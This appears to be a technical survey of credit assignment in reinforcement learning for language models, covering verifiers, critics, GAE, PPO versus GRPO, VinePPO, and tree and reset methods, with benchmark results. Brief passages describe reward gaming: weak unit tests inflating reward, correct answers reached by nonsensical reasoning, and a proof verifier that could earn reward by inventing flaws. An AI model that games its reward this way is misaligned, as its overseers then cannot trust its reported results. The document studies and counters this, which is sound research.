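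Some content-dependent errors are fairly harmless. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. The policy had no general way to produce the programs that the tests wrongly accepted.

### How little a pass or fail can tell

A pass/fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit of information per answer. It carries less when the result is predictable. For a success rate p, the average is

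H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this is 1 bit. At p = 0.05 it is 0.22 + 0.07 = 0.29 bits, because most results are predictable failures. Verifier errors reduce it further. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the reward provides 0.62 bits of information about whether an answer is correct at p = 0.5, and 0.15 bits at p = 0.05, where more than half of the accepted answers are wrong.

A pass/fail reward carries at most one bit of information, but identifying one decisive token among 20,000 takes about 14, so a single reward can't do it. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, and all of its pass/fail results would fit in 0.7 megabytes. Its large improvement from so little feedback suggests that the reward mostly selected among skills the model already had from pretraining.

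A graded reward can distinguish between two failed attempts, which a pass/fail reward scores the same. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) tests a reward equal to the log-probability that the policy gives the reference answer after its own reasoning. Compared with a pass/fail reward on the same data, average accuracy was the same in mathematics and science (31.5 percent) and higher on general questions (36.4 against 34.6 percent). The extra detail helps only if it reflects the quality of the reasoning, and this score also depends on the wording of the reference answer.

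### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a correct answer with a nonsensical explanation. The question is how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got 12.

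An answer check gives this solution full marks, and equal credit makes the nonsensical sentence more likely along with everything else. Even exact advantages might not penalize it, because the sentence does not lower the expected reward if the policy usually gets to 12 after writing it. The problem is that the reward measures only whether the final answer is correct. Guessing creates the same problem. R1's science questions had four to eight options, so a blind guess would be right 12.5 to 25 percent of the time.

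Uesato and colleagues measured how often solutions with correct final answers contained mistakes, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They trained one version on its own sampled solutions that had a correct final answer, and another to imitate solutions that people had written. At test time each model produced 96 solutions per problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. For each model evaluated this way, human raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers for mistakes.

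| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with correct answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with correct answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Own solutions chosen by the reward model | Reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two versions got nearly the same number of answers right, but the one trained on outcomes more often reached them through flawed reasoning. The size of that gap is uncertain. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7 percent if only one did.

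The last row is more surprising. That reward model learned only to predict whether the final answer would be correct, yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps more often (85 percent) than with the actual outcomes (77 percent). Recognizing a sound step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to correct answers.

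### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no final number to match, so its reward must come from reading the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade complete proofs: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Experts graded sample proofs, and the grading model's reward was higher the closer its grade came to theirs.

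The verifier could still earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade while inventing the flaw. The researchers trained a second grader to check whether the reported problems existed and justified the grade, then multiplied the verifier's reward by this grader's score. The second grader's average score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of grading accuracy.

The proof-writing model also had to grade its own work. If the output had the right format, its reward was

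R = 0.76 · (proof grade) + 0.24 · (quality of self-assessment)

The second term was high only if the model's own grade matched the verifier's and its stated reasons were sound. A model that wrote a worthless proof and called it perfect got a reward of 0. If it accurately described the flaws instead, it got 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate self-assessment got 1.

As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find. The researchers labeled new proofs for further training by running the verifier many times on each one and using the second grader to confirm any problems the verifier found. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely.

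DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs, so the results do not depend on the model's own verifier. Producing the proofs took a lot of computation, with a pool of 64 proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each proof, and up to 16 rounds of revision.

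The proof grade is still an outcome reward, even though the verifier reads every step. The verifier may identify exactly where a proof goes wrong, but the researchers trained with GRPO, so the flawed line gets the same credit as the sound ones.

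## Critics that predict the outcome from a partial answer

A critic is a network that reads a partial answer and predicts its value (the expected final reward). These predictions let different parts of the same answer receive different credit, even when the only reward comes at the end. Developers usually start from a copy of a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number.

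The critic learns from the same rollouts as the policy. For every prefix of a sampled answer, training reduces the squared error (V(sₜ) − R)² between the critic's prediction V(sₜ) and the answer's final reward R. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average reward of rollouts that continue from that prefix. In the three-step example, four in five rollouts succeed after method A, so the prediction there should settle at 0.8. On real problems, long prefixes rarely occur twice, so the critic has to generalize from similar ones.

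Verifiers and process reward models (PRMs) can also be language models that output a number, but they estimate different things.

| Model | What it reads | What it estimates | Does the right output change as the policy improves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A finished answer | Whether the answer is correct | No |
| PRM | A step and the text before it | How good the step is, by the standard of its training labels | Usually not |
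| Critic | A prefix | How often the current policy will succeed from here | Yes |

Suppose a solution contains an arithmetic slip, but the policy corrects it and reaches the right answer nine times out of ten. A PRM trained to detect mistakes should give the slip a low score, while an accurate critic should still predict 0.9.

A critic also goes out of date. If training raises the chance of a right calculation after method A from 0.8 to 0.95, a verifier needs no change, but a critic that still predicts 0.8 is now wrong. It therefore has to keep training alongside the policy. (VinePPO, covered in the next section, samples fresh continuations instead of training a critic.)

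### Generalized advantage estimation

The safest way to use a critic is as a baseline, which gives each token the advantage R − V(sₜ). An inaccurate prediction then adds noise but no bias. But everything that happens after a token still affects its credit. In the rollout that picks A and then miscalculates, picking A gets an advantage of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, even if the critic correctly predicts 0.8 after A.

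Bootstrapping replaces the final reward with one of the critic's later predictions. Picking A then gets a credit of 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, its exact advantage, and the later miscalculation doesn't affect it. But any error in the critic's prediction after A now adds directly to A's credit.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which dates from 2015, mixes the two approaches. It starts from the one-step error, the change in the critic's prediction when the policy adds a token:

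δₜ = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the last token, the reward R replaces the next prediction. Summing k consecutive errors cancels the predictions in between and leaves V(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ), the estimate that bootstraps after k tokens. Summing to the end of a T-token answer leaves R − V(sₜ).

GAE averages these estimates with weights (1 − λ), (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, and gives the remaining weight, λ^(T−t), to the estimate that uses the actual reward. The error δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate that waits more than l tokens. The weights of those estimates add up to λˡ, so the average simplifies to

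Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + … + λ^(T−t)·δ_T

With λ = 0, only the next prediction counts. With λ = 1, the critic is just a baseline. For the rollout that picks A and miscalculates, an accurate critic gives one-step errors of +0.3, −0.8 and 0:

| λ | Picks method A | Miscalculates | Copies out the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |

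An inaccurate critic makes low values of λ risky. For example, one critic in the first section predicts 0.1 after A instead of 0.8 and is right everywhere else. With this critic, A's average credit is −0.4 + 0.7λ and B's is −0.3. Training therefore favors B, the worse method, when λ is below 1/7. The gap between the two methods reaches its correct value of 0.6 only when λ = 1.

In a long answer, even a λ close to 1 can leave the real outcome with almost no weight in an early token's advantage. The reward enters only through the last temporal-difference error, and its weight is multiplied by λ for every token between the early token and the end of the answer.

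| λ | Weight at 100 tokens' distance | At 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | about 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Why PPO's critic failed on long answers

PPO's usual setting, λ = 0.95, comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this setting to train a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. The model's answers became much shorter, and its accuracy on AIME problems was only 5.6 percent.

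They blamed part of the collapse on initializing the critic from a reward model, a common practice. A reward model learns to score finished answers and tends to rate unfinished ones lower. The critic's predictions therefore rose as an answer went on, which gave tokens undeserved credit, especially early ones. A bonus shared by every possible next token would cancel out, as a baseline does, so the harm presumably came from tokens that made an answer look closer to finished and so got a larger bonus.

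The critic's training targets were also faulty. PPO code often computes the target for a prefix by adding the GAE advantage to the critic's old prediction. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early prefix consists almost entirely of the critic's own predictions, so the critic learns little from the actual outcome.

Yuan and colleagues made two fixes to PPO. They pretrained the critic on the actual rewards of answers from a frozen policy, and they used λ = 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower λ for the policy's advantages. Pretraining alone raised AIME accuracy to 29.4 percent, and both fixes together raised it to 41.9 percent, compared with 35.8 percent for GRPO. With a longer length limit, the fixed PPO scored 48.8 percent on AIME 2024 and GRPO scored 38.9 percent, but their scores on science questions and programming were nearly the same.

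A fixed λ still treats short and long answers very differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, made it depend on the answer's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(α·l)

The paper sets α to 0.05, which gives λ = 0.8 for a 100-token answer, 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. At the first token of a long answer, the real outcome then has a weight of about e^(−1/α), whatever the length. For α = 0.05 this is about two parts in a billion, so the training signal for early tokens still comes almost entirely from the critic.

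*VAPO*'s full method reached 60 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 50 percent for DAPO, which has no critic. Accuracy fell to 45 percent without the length-dependent λ and to 11 percent without critic pretraining. Not all of the ten-point lead over DAPO came from the critic, because *VAPO* also trained the model to imitate its own correct answers. Without that training, the model scored 54 percent.

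*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a simpler solution, using plain PPO with λ = 1 and starting the critic from an ordinary pretrained model instead of a reward model. Its 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 percent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47.0 percent for the same base model after ten times as many training steps. With λ = 0.95, the reward rose slowly and fluctuated.

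The two groups disagree about whether to use λ = 1 for the policy. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, it gave 29.4 percent on AIME, against 41.9 percent for λ = 0.99. Batch size may explain some of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, which reduces the extra noise from λ = 1 but would not remove the bias from a lower λ.

### Showing the critic the reference solution

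Developers discard the critic after training, so it can use information that the policy will never have. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls such a critic privileged. For example, a critic that can see the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle only has to check the policy's partial solution against it. Without the grid, the critic has to solve much of the puzzle itself to predict the outcome well.

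A privileged critic adds no bias if the policy's advantages use λ = 1, so that the critic serves only as a baseline, and if the critic's extra information is independent of the next token given the prefix. Like any other baseline, the critic's prediction then contributes zero to the policy gradient on average.

The second condition lets the critic use a reference solution, a grading rubric, or the other answers in a group and their rewards, but nothing that depends on the rest of the same answer, such as later tokens, tool outputs or the final reward. A critic given the final reward could predict it perfectly. Every advantage would then be R − R = 0, and the policy would learn nothing.

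With λ below 1, an imperfect critic can bias the update whether or not it has privileged information. Venkatraman and colleagues nevertheless found that λ = 0.999888 worked significantly better than λ = 1 on a set of short reasoning tasks. Even this small reduction in λ cuts the real outcome's weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer to 40 percent of what it is at λ = 1.

In the main experiments, which used λ = 1 and a 4-billion-parameter model, training with the privileged critic earned a higher reward than training with an ordinary critic in all four comparisons. It also beat the group-average baseline in the three comparisons that included one. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where the ordinary critic did worse than the group average. On a task of predicting a program's inputs or outputs, the critic's only extra information was the other three answers in the group and their rewards,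 so the method can work without a reference solution. Each method had two or three training runs per task. The comparisons between critics matched the amount of computation, but those with the group average matched only the number of sampled answers.

The same researchers also combined the critic with the leave-one-out average from the section on whole-answer rewards. Their baseline, TETHER, is

b = (1 − ρ) · (leave-one-out average) + ρ · V(sₜ)

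Training starts at ρ = 0 and adjusts ρ to the mixture that best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. Fitting ρ to the current batch would introduce bias by letting an answer's own reward influence its baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and did worse than it on Sudoku.

### Finding the faults in a critic recipe

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, tested a series of repairs on 1,460 mathematics problems that their model could already solve. A sound method should reach nearly full reward on such a small set, so any failure points to a fault in the training procedure. PPO collapsed even with λ = 1 until they replaced its rule for limiting updates. They then used λ = 0.99 as a stress test, because critic errors would affect the policy more than with λ = 1.

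Ordinary critics can predict impossible values, such as 1.4 for a reward that is either 0 or 1. The researchers passed the critic's raw output z through a function that always stays within the range:

V = 1/2 + arctan(z)/π

This removed the extreme predictions and stabilized training.

Explained variance, a common measure of a critic's accuracy, turned out to be misleading. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a critic that does no better than a constant. While policy training remained unstable, explained variance rose quickly toward 1 because it was calculated against targets built from the critic's own predictions. Training the critic on the actual rewards, as Yuan and colleagues had done, made policy training steadier, and measuring accuracy against those rewards gave more believable numbers.

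Qi and colleagues also stopped normalizing advantages over each batch. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation turns advantages of 0.02 and −0.02 into 1 and −1, so noise keeps causing large updates to a nearly perfect policy. Subtracting the batch mean can turn a small positive advantage negative. Removing both operations improved accuracy on new problems in the small test but made only a modest difference on a set of 40,300 problems.

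Showing the critic the reference answer sped up learning on both sets, but on the small set, accuracy on new problems peaked earlier and then declined, a sign of overfitting. On open-ended questions graded with rubrics, showing the critic the rubric made its predictions more accurate but did not improve the policy.

The combined method sampled one answer per prompt, while Dr. GRPO sampled 16 answers for each of fewer prompts. The combined method beat Dr. GRPO in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one of two 30-billion-parameter models, and roughly tied on the other. Both methods used the same total number of answers, but the comparisons don't count the computation and memory that the critic needs.

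### Training on one rollout per prompt

A method that compares rollouts within a group has to wait for the slowest one. When agents use tools, some rollouts take much longer than others, and the policy may have changed several times before the last one in a group finishes, which makes the earlier ones off-policy. A critic removes the need for groups, so training can use each rollout as soon as it finishes.

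*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method built on this idea. SAO pretrains the critic on a large set of answers and updates it twice for every policy update. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, because these had made training unstable. Its version of GAE skips from the last token before a tool's output to the first token the model writes afterward.

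A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO solved 29.8 percent of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 27.0 percent for GRPO with the same update rule and 23.0 percent before training. On AIME 2025 with a Python tool, SAO scored 97.3 percent and GRPO 93.5 percent. Replacing the critic with an average of each prompt's eight most recent rewards cut the AIME score to 79.8 percent. Unfreezing the attention layers lowered the score by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME, another set of competition problems. SAO was also used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

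SAO depends heavily on its pretrained critic. *Li²SAO* (2026) reproduced SAO without the large-scale pretraining, and this version lagged behind GRPO early on, on both single-turn reasoning and tool-use tasks. It proposes starting with group comparisons and switching to single rollouts once the critic is accurate enough. An accurate critic then helped assign credit across long sequences of tool use, but on single-turn reasoning it added little beyond one baseline for the whole answer.

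A full-size critic also takes a lot of compute. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) replaced it with several small ones, each trained on a different share of the prompts. Where the critics agree, the method drops the advantages from the policy update, on the assumption that there is little left to learn. Where they disagree strongly, it turns off the bonus for random exploration.

Most of the 2026 methods bootstrap less than their predecessors. The last column below gives the weight of the real outcome at the first token of a long answer.

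| Method | Setting for the policy's advantages | Weight of the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | λ = 0.95 | about 0 |
| *VAPO* | α = 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| Qi and colleagues | α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Hou and colleagues | α = 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, main experiments | λ = 1 | 1 |

### PPO and GRPO at matched batch sizes

Most comparisons of critics with group averages use a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They used the same update rule for PPO and GRPO, so the two methods differed mainly in how they estimated advantages.

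Their explanation of the results concerns the direction of the update. A method's alignment, c, is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient estimate and the true policy gradient, so c = 1 means that the method is right on average about the direction. Its noise scale, ν, is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

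c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch shrinks the noise term, but it cannot raise the result above c. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic tends to lower both ν and c, which helps with small batches and hurts with large ones. Setting the two methods' formulas equal, squaring both sides and solving for B gives the batch size at which GRPO overtakes PPO:

B* = (c²_PPO · ν_GRPO − c²_GRPO · ν_PPO) / (c²_GRPO − c²_PPO)

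Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 400. Their expected cosines are equal at (0.64 × 400 − 100) / 0.36 ≈ 433 rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the expected cosine is 0.57 for PPO and 0.45 for GRPO. With 2,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO.

The researchers measured these quantities in two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run. In the running task, the formula predicted the expected cosine with a median error of 0.003. PPO always had the lower alignment there, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions per episode to 4,032 with 200 actions, so longer tasks needed larger batches.

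The language-model results follow the same pattern. On mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 answers. With batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO tied the PPO variants that bootstrapped lightly and beat the one that bootstrapped heavily (α = 0.1). In the other test, a 4-billion-parameter agent learned to complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, with up to 64 turns per attempt. The table shows its average score on two sets of new tasks.

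| Rollouts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO's lead over GRPO reached 5.9 points at 512 rollouts and disappeared at 2,048. A critic can save computation when the number of rollouts is small. PPO with 128 rollouts per update took an estimated 91 GPU-hours to match the accuracy that GRPO reached with 512 rollouts and 342 GPU-hours. The 91 hours exclude about 50 hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Counting all of that pretraining toward one run would bring its total to about 141 hours, less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 percent less computation.

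Better credit for individual actions may not be the main reason the critic helped. In the control tasks, PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 (on a scale from 0 to 1) of PPO with α = 1.5 at every batch size. The researchers did not test λ = 1 with language models.

Their language-model critics also had privileged information. In mathematics, this made little difference to the trained policies, which differed by at most 0.3 points on average across five benchmarks. By the last token, a critic that saw the reference answer explained 97 percent of the variance in rewards, against 53 percent for one that did not, but the two were almost equally accurate near the start of an answer, when most of the policy's choices were still to come. For the terminal tasks, the critic saw the grading tests and the target state, and no comparison shows how PPO would have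 done without them.

The terminal results come from a single training run for each method and batch size. Their error bars reflect only repeated testing of the finished models, so another training run could change the scores by more than the error bars show. Each language-model setting used one starting model and a fixed number of updates. The gradient measurements supporting the crossover formula come only from the control tasks. The PPO runs also normalized advantages over each batch, which Qi and colleagues advise against, so with a better recipe the critic might keep its lead at larger batch sizes.

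## Measuring value by resampling from a partial answer

A critic predicts the value of a prefix, but we can also measure it. Give the policy the prompt and the first part of an answer, let it finish the answer K times, and average the rewards:

V̂(s) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ

Measuring before and after a step and subtracting gives an estimate of the step's advantage. The estimate needs no extra network and can't go out of date, because the current policy writes the continuations. (Researchers also use such continuations to label training data for PRMs, as a later section describes.)

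*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) trained language models this way. The name comes from a 2015 method that needed an environment that could return to an earlier state, and few can. A language model can do this if it is given the earlier text again.

### Nine continuations in the three-step example

VinePPO estimates each value by averaging the rewards of K = 9 continuations. After method A, where the true value is 0.8, the reward of one continuation has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so the average of nine has a standard error of 0.4/3 ≈ 0.13. At the start, where the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.17. The estimated advantage of A is the difference between the two averages, so its standard error is √(0.13² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.21, while the true advantage is 0.3. The estimate is negative about 5 percent of the time and exactly zero about 8 percent of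 the time. These errors average out over many answers, and the average update is correct even with K = 1.

A 20-step answer needs a measurement before each step, which takes 180 continuations at 9 per measurement. It needs none after the last step because the reward is already known. Later continuations are shorter, so if all steps have the same length, the continuations contain as many tokens as 9 × (20 + 19 + … + 1)/20 = 94.5 full answers. For an answer of 20,000 tokens, that is about 1.9 million tokens.

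More ordinary rollouts might be a better use of the same computation. Suppose we know the starting value is 0.5. With equal credit, it takes 16 rollouts to reduce the standard error of the push toward A to a third of the signal. With nine continuations after step 1 of each rollout, two rollouts are enough, but that makes 20 samples in total. The 16 ordinary rollouts also train the other steps, whereas VinePPO discards its continuations after measuring the value.

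Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that careful updates are worth the extra sampling when the model is already capable. They add that hard problems with checkable answers are scarce, so it is important to learn as much as possible from each one.

### How VinePPO compared with PPO

The researchers first tested how well PPO's critic could rank steps. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, estimated the true value of each with 256 continuations, and checked whether the critic scored the best step highest. For most of training, it did hardly better than chance (one in five), even though its explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can presumably explain that much variance by recognizing which problems are hard, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one.

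VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The gap was larger on MATH, the harder set. Each update took longer than with PPO, but VinePPO needed fewer updates to match PPO's best accuracy.

| Model | PPO, time per update | VinePPO, time per update | Reduction in updates | Reduction in total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
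| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures are consistent for the larger model but not for the smaller one. With nine times fewer updates, each taking 4.75 times as long, the smaller model would train 1.9 times faster, not 3.0 times. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy and shortened total training time.

The PPO runs used λ = 1, so the critic's poor ranking of steps left extra noise in the updates but could not have biased them. The comparison predates most of the critic repairs described in the previous section, and it limited answers to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than current reasoning models write.

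An individual advantage can point to a mistake, but it may only reflect chance. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The model set out to compute f(4) instead of finding the x for which f(x) = 4. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and all the others had 0. In another solution, rewriting a fraction had an advantage of −0.3 and the next step had +0.4, though neither step was wrong or insightful. Chance could explain both numbers, because both advantages use the value estimated between the two steps. If that estimate is too low, it lowers the first advantage and raises the second by the same amount.

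### Longer segments and low-probability tokens

Measuring value at fewer points takes less compute. *Segment Policy Optimization* (SPO; Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer into segments based on the policy's uncertainty. It marks every token whose probability was below a threshold, ends a segment after every five marked tokens, and samples nine continuations from each boundary. Ending a segment after every two marked tokens worked only slightly better, while ending one after every 100 worked much worse.

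SPO also applies a segment's advantage only to its low-probability tokens, on the reasoning that a token the policy was almost certain to write can't have changed the value much. The researchers tested this masking on GSM8K with the 1.1-billion-parameter model that Kazemnejad and colleagues had used:

| Method | Credit to all tokens | Credit to low-probability tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7% | 53.6% |
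| SPO | 55.0% | 56.7% |

SPO's lead over ordinary GRPO is 11 points, but masking alone gives GRPO nearly 8 of them without any resampling.

For longer answers, SPO reuses its continuations as training data by arranging them in a tree. The policy writes six versions of the first segment, continues each in six ways, and completes each of those in six ways, which gives 216 answers. A segment's value is the average of its branches' values, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of all segments with the same parent. Answers on the same branch share their early text, which the policy generates only once.

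On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with the tree method scored 73.6 percent when answers were limited to 2,000 tokens, compared with 62.0 percent for GRPO. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the scores were 84.8 and 84.0 percent. The model seems mainly to have learned to answer in fewer tokens, which Guo and colleagues attribute to more precise credit assignment.

### Trees in ordinary groups

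Answers in a GRPO group sometimes begin with the same tokens, so they already form a tree. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, estimate the value of a prefix as the average reward of the answers in the group that contain it. Their method, TEMPO, adds the change in this value to GRPO's advantage:

Aᵢ,ₜ = (Rᵢ − mean(R) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)) / std(R)

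In an earlier section, a group of four rollouts contained one that picked A and succeeded, one that picked A and miscalculated, and two that picked B and failed. The estimated value is 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after A and 0 after B. The second rollout then gets:

| Step | Exact advantage | GRPO | TEMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks method A | +0.3 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Miscalculates | −0.8 | −0.58 | −1.73 |
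| Copies out the result | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Unlike GRPO, TEMPO doesn't penalize the choice of A, and it penalizes the miscalculation three times as much. But at the first split, the correction simply doubles GRPO's total credit for choosing A, from +1.15 to +2.31. TEMPO therefore works partly by putting extra weight on the tokens where answers diverge, much as SPO's masking does.

TEMPO raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH to 87.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for GRPO, but the gain was only about 0.5 to 2 points in a separate test that varied the group size with the same model. Trees also form only where answers happen to overlap. Groups of seven answers had between 7 and 11 branches, and 7 means that all the answers diverged at the same point. The correction therefore reached very few tokens.

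Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that plain GRPO already gives shared prefixes separate credit. A token in a shared prefix has the same gradient in every answer that starts with that prefix, so adding up those answers' advantages has the same effect as giving each copy of the token the average advantage. In the example, the two copies of A get advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, and giving both 0.58 would produce the same update. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss averaged over all tokens in the group.

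The theorem restates GRPO's usual update and adds no information about the steps. When answers share no prefix, the supposed process reward is just the outcome reward. But Sullivan and Koller report that prefixes often overlap in real training.

Sullivan and Koller also see a flaw in GRPO, which can give negative credit to the opening of a successful answer if other answers with the same opening failed. Exact advantages also do this, and correctly so. In the three-step example, a successful rollout through B gets −0.3 for picking B. Sullivan and Koller modify GRPO to adjust for how many answers share each step, and they report better accuracy and roughly twice the training speed. However, the modification changes the objective, because the policy gradient itself gives more weight to prefixes that the policy produces more often.

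### Resetting to the step that went wrong

VinePPO measures value at every step, including many that don't affect the outcome. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead pick one point in a failed answer and have the policy write several new endings from there. Their two methods differ only in how they pick the point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses a step at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) tells the policy that its answer is wrong, asks it to name the first faulty step, and resets to just before that step.

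For each problem, the policy writes four answers from the beginning and four endings from the reset point. GRPO's formula then compares the four answers with one another and, separately, the four endings with one another. The gradient for the endings excludes the shared prefix.

The choice of reset point matters a lot. In a rollout that picks A and then miscalculates, resetting to just before the calculation gives each ending an 80 percent chance of success, so four endings include both successes and failures 59 percent of the time. If the reset comes one step later, after the miscalculation, all four endings always fail and the group provides no learning signal.

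The paper's theorem describes the benefit of good reset points. It calls a prefix improvable if some next step has an advantage of at least τ. Let p be the share of the prefixes the policy visits that are improvable, and suppose the others offer almost no room for gain. The theorem concerns conservative policy iteration, an algorithm from 2002 that estimates which actions are better and moves the policy part of the way toward them. For answers with H steps and a maximum reward of R_max per step:

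| Reset points | Samples needed, in proportion to | Guaranteed improvement per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/(τ²p²) | τ²p²/(8·H·R_max) |
| Improvable prefixes only | 1/τ² | τ²p/(16·H·R_max) |

With random resets, the possible gain averages only about p·τ, because most prefixes contribute almost nothing. Detecting an average that is only p times as large takes 1/p² times as many samples. For p = 0.1, an oracle that recognizes improvable prefixes cuts the samples needed by a factor of 100 and raises the guaranteed improvement fivefold. For p = 0.5, it cuts the samples by a factor of four and leaves the guarantee unchanged.

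These figures assume the oracle makes no mistakes and leave out the computation spent on prefixes it rejects. The theorem also covers only one update of an algorithm that differs from SRPO, so it explains why locating errors could help but doesn't predict how much SRPO will gain.

### What the reset experiments found

Samanta and colleagues trained two models on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks, with three training runs per method. SRPO had the best score on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table shows five of the results for Qwen, with standard deviations across the three runs.

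| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | RRPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 71.4 | 69.5 ± 2.8 | 69.6 ± 3.9 | 74.9 ± 0.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Materials science | 30.0 | 29.4 ± 5.7 | 37.5 ± 2.9 | 39.3 ± 2.6 |
| Physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |

No method improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on. The large gains were in other subjects, and better credit for mathematical steps does not obviously explain them. GRPO barely changed the model, so it is a weak baseline.

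Random resets account for most of SRPO's gain over GRPO on the last three benchmarks. With OLMo, however, RRPO did worse than GRPO on the same three, and its scores varied widely between runs. SPO's tree method scored close to GRPO on most of the benchmarks in the table.

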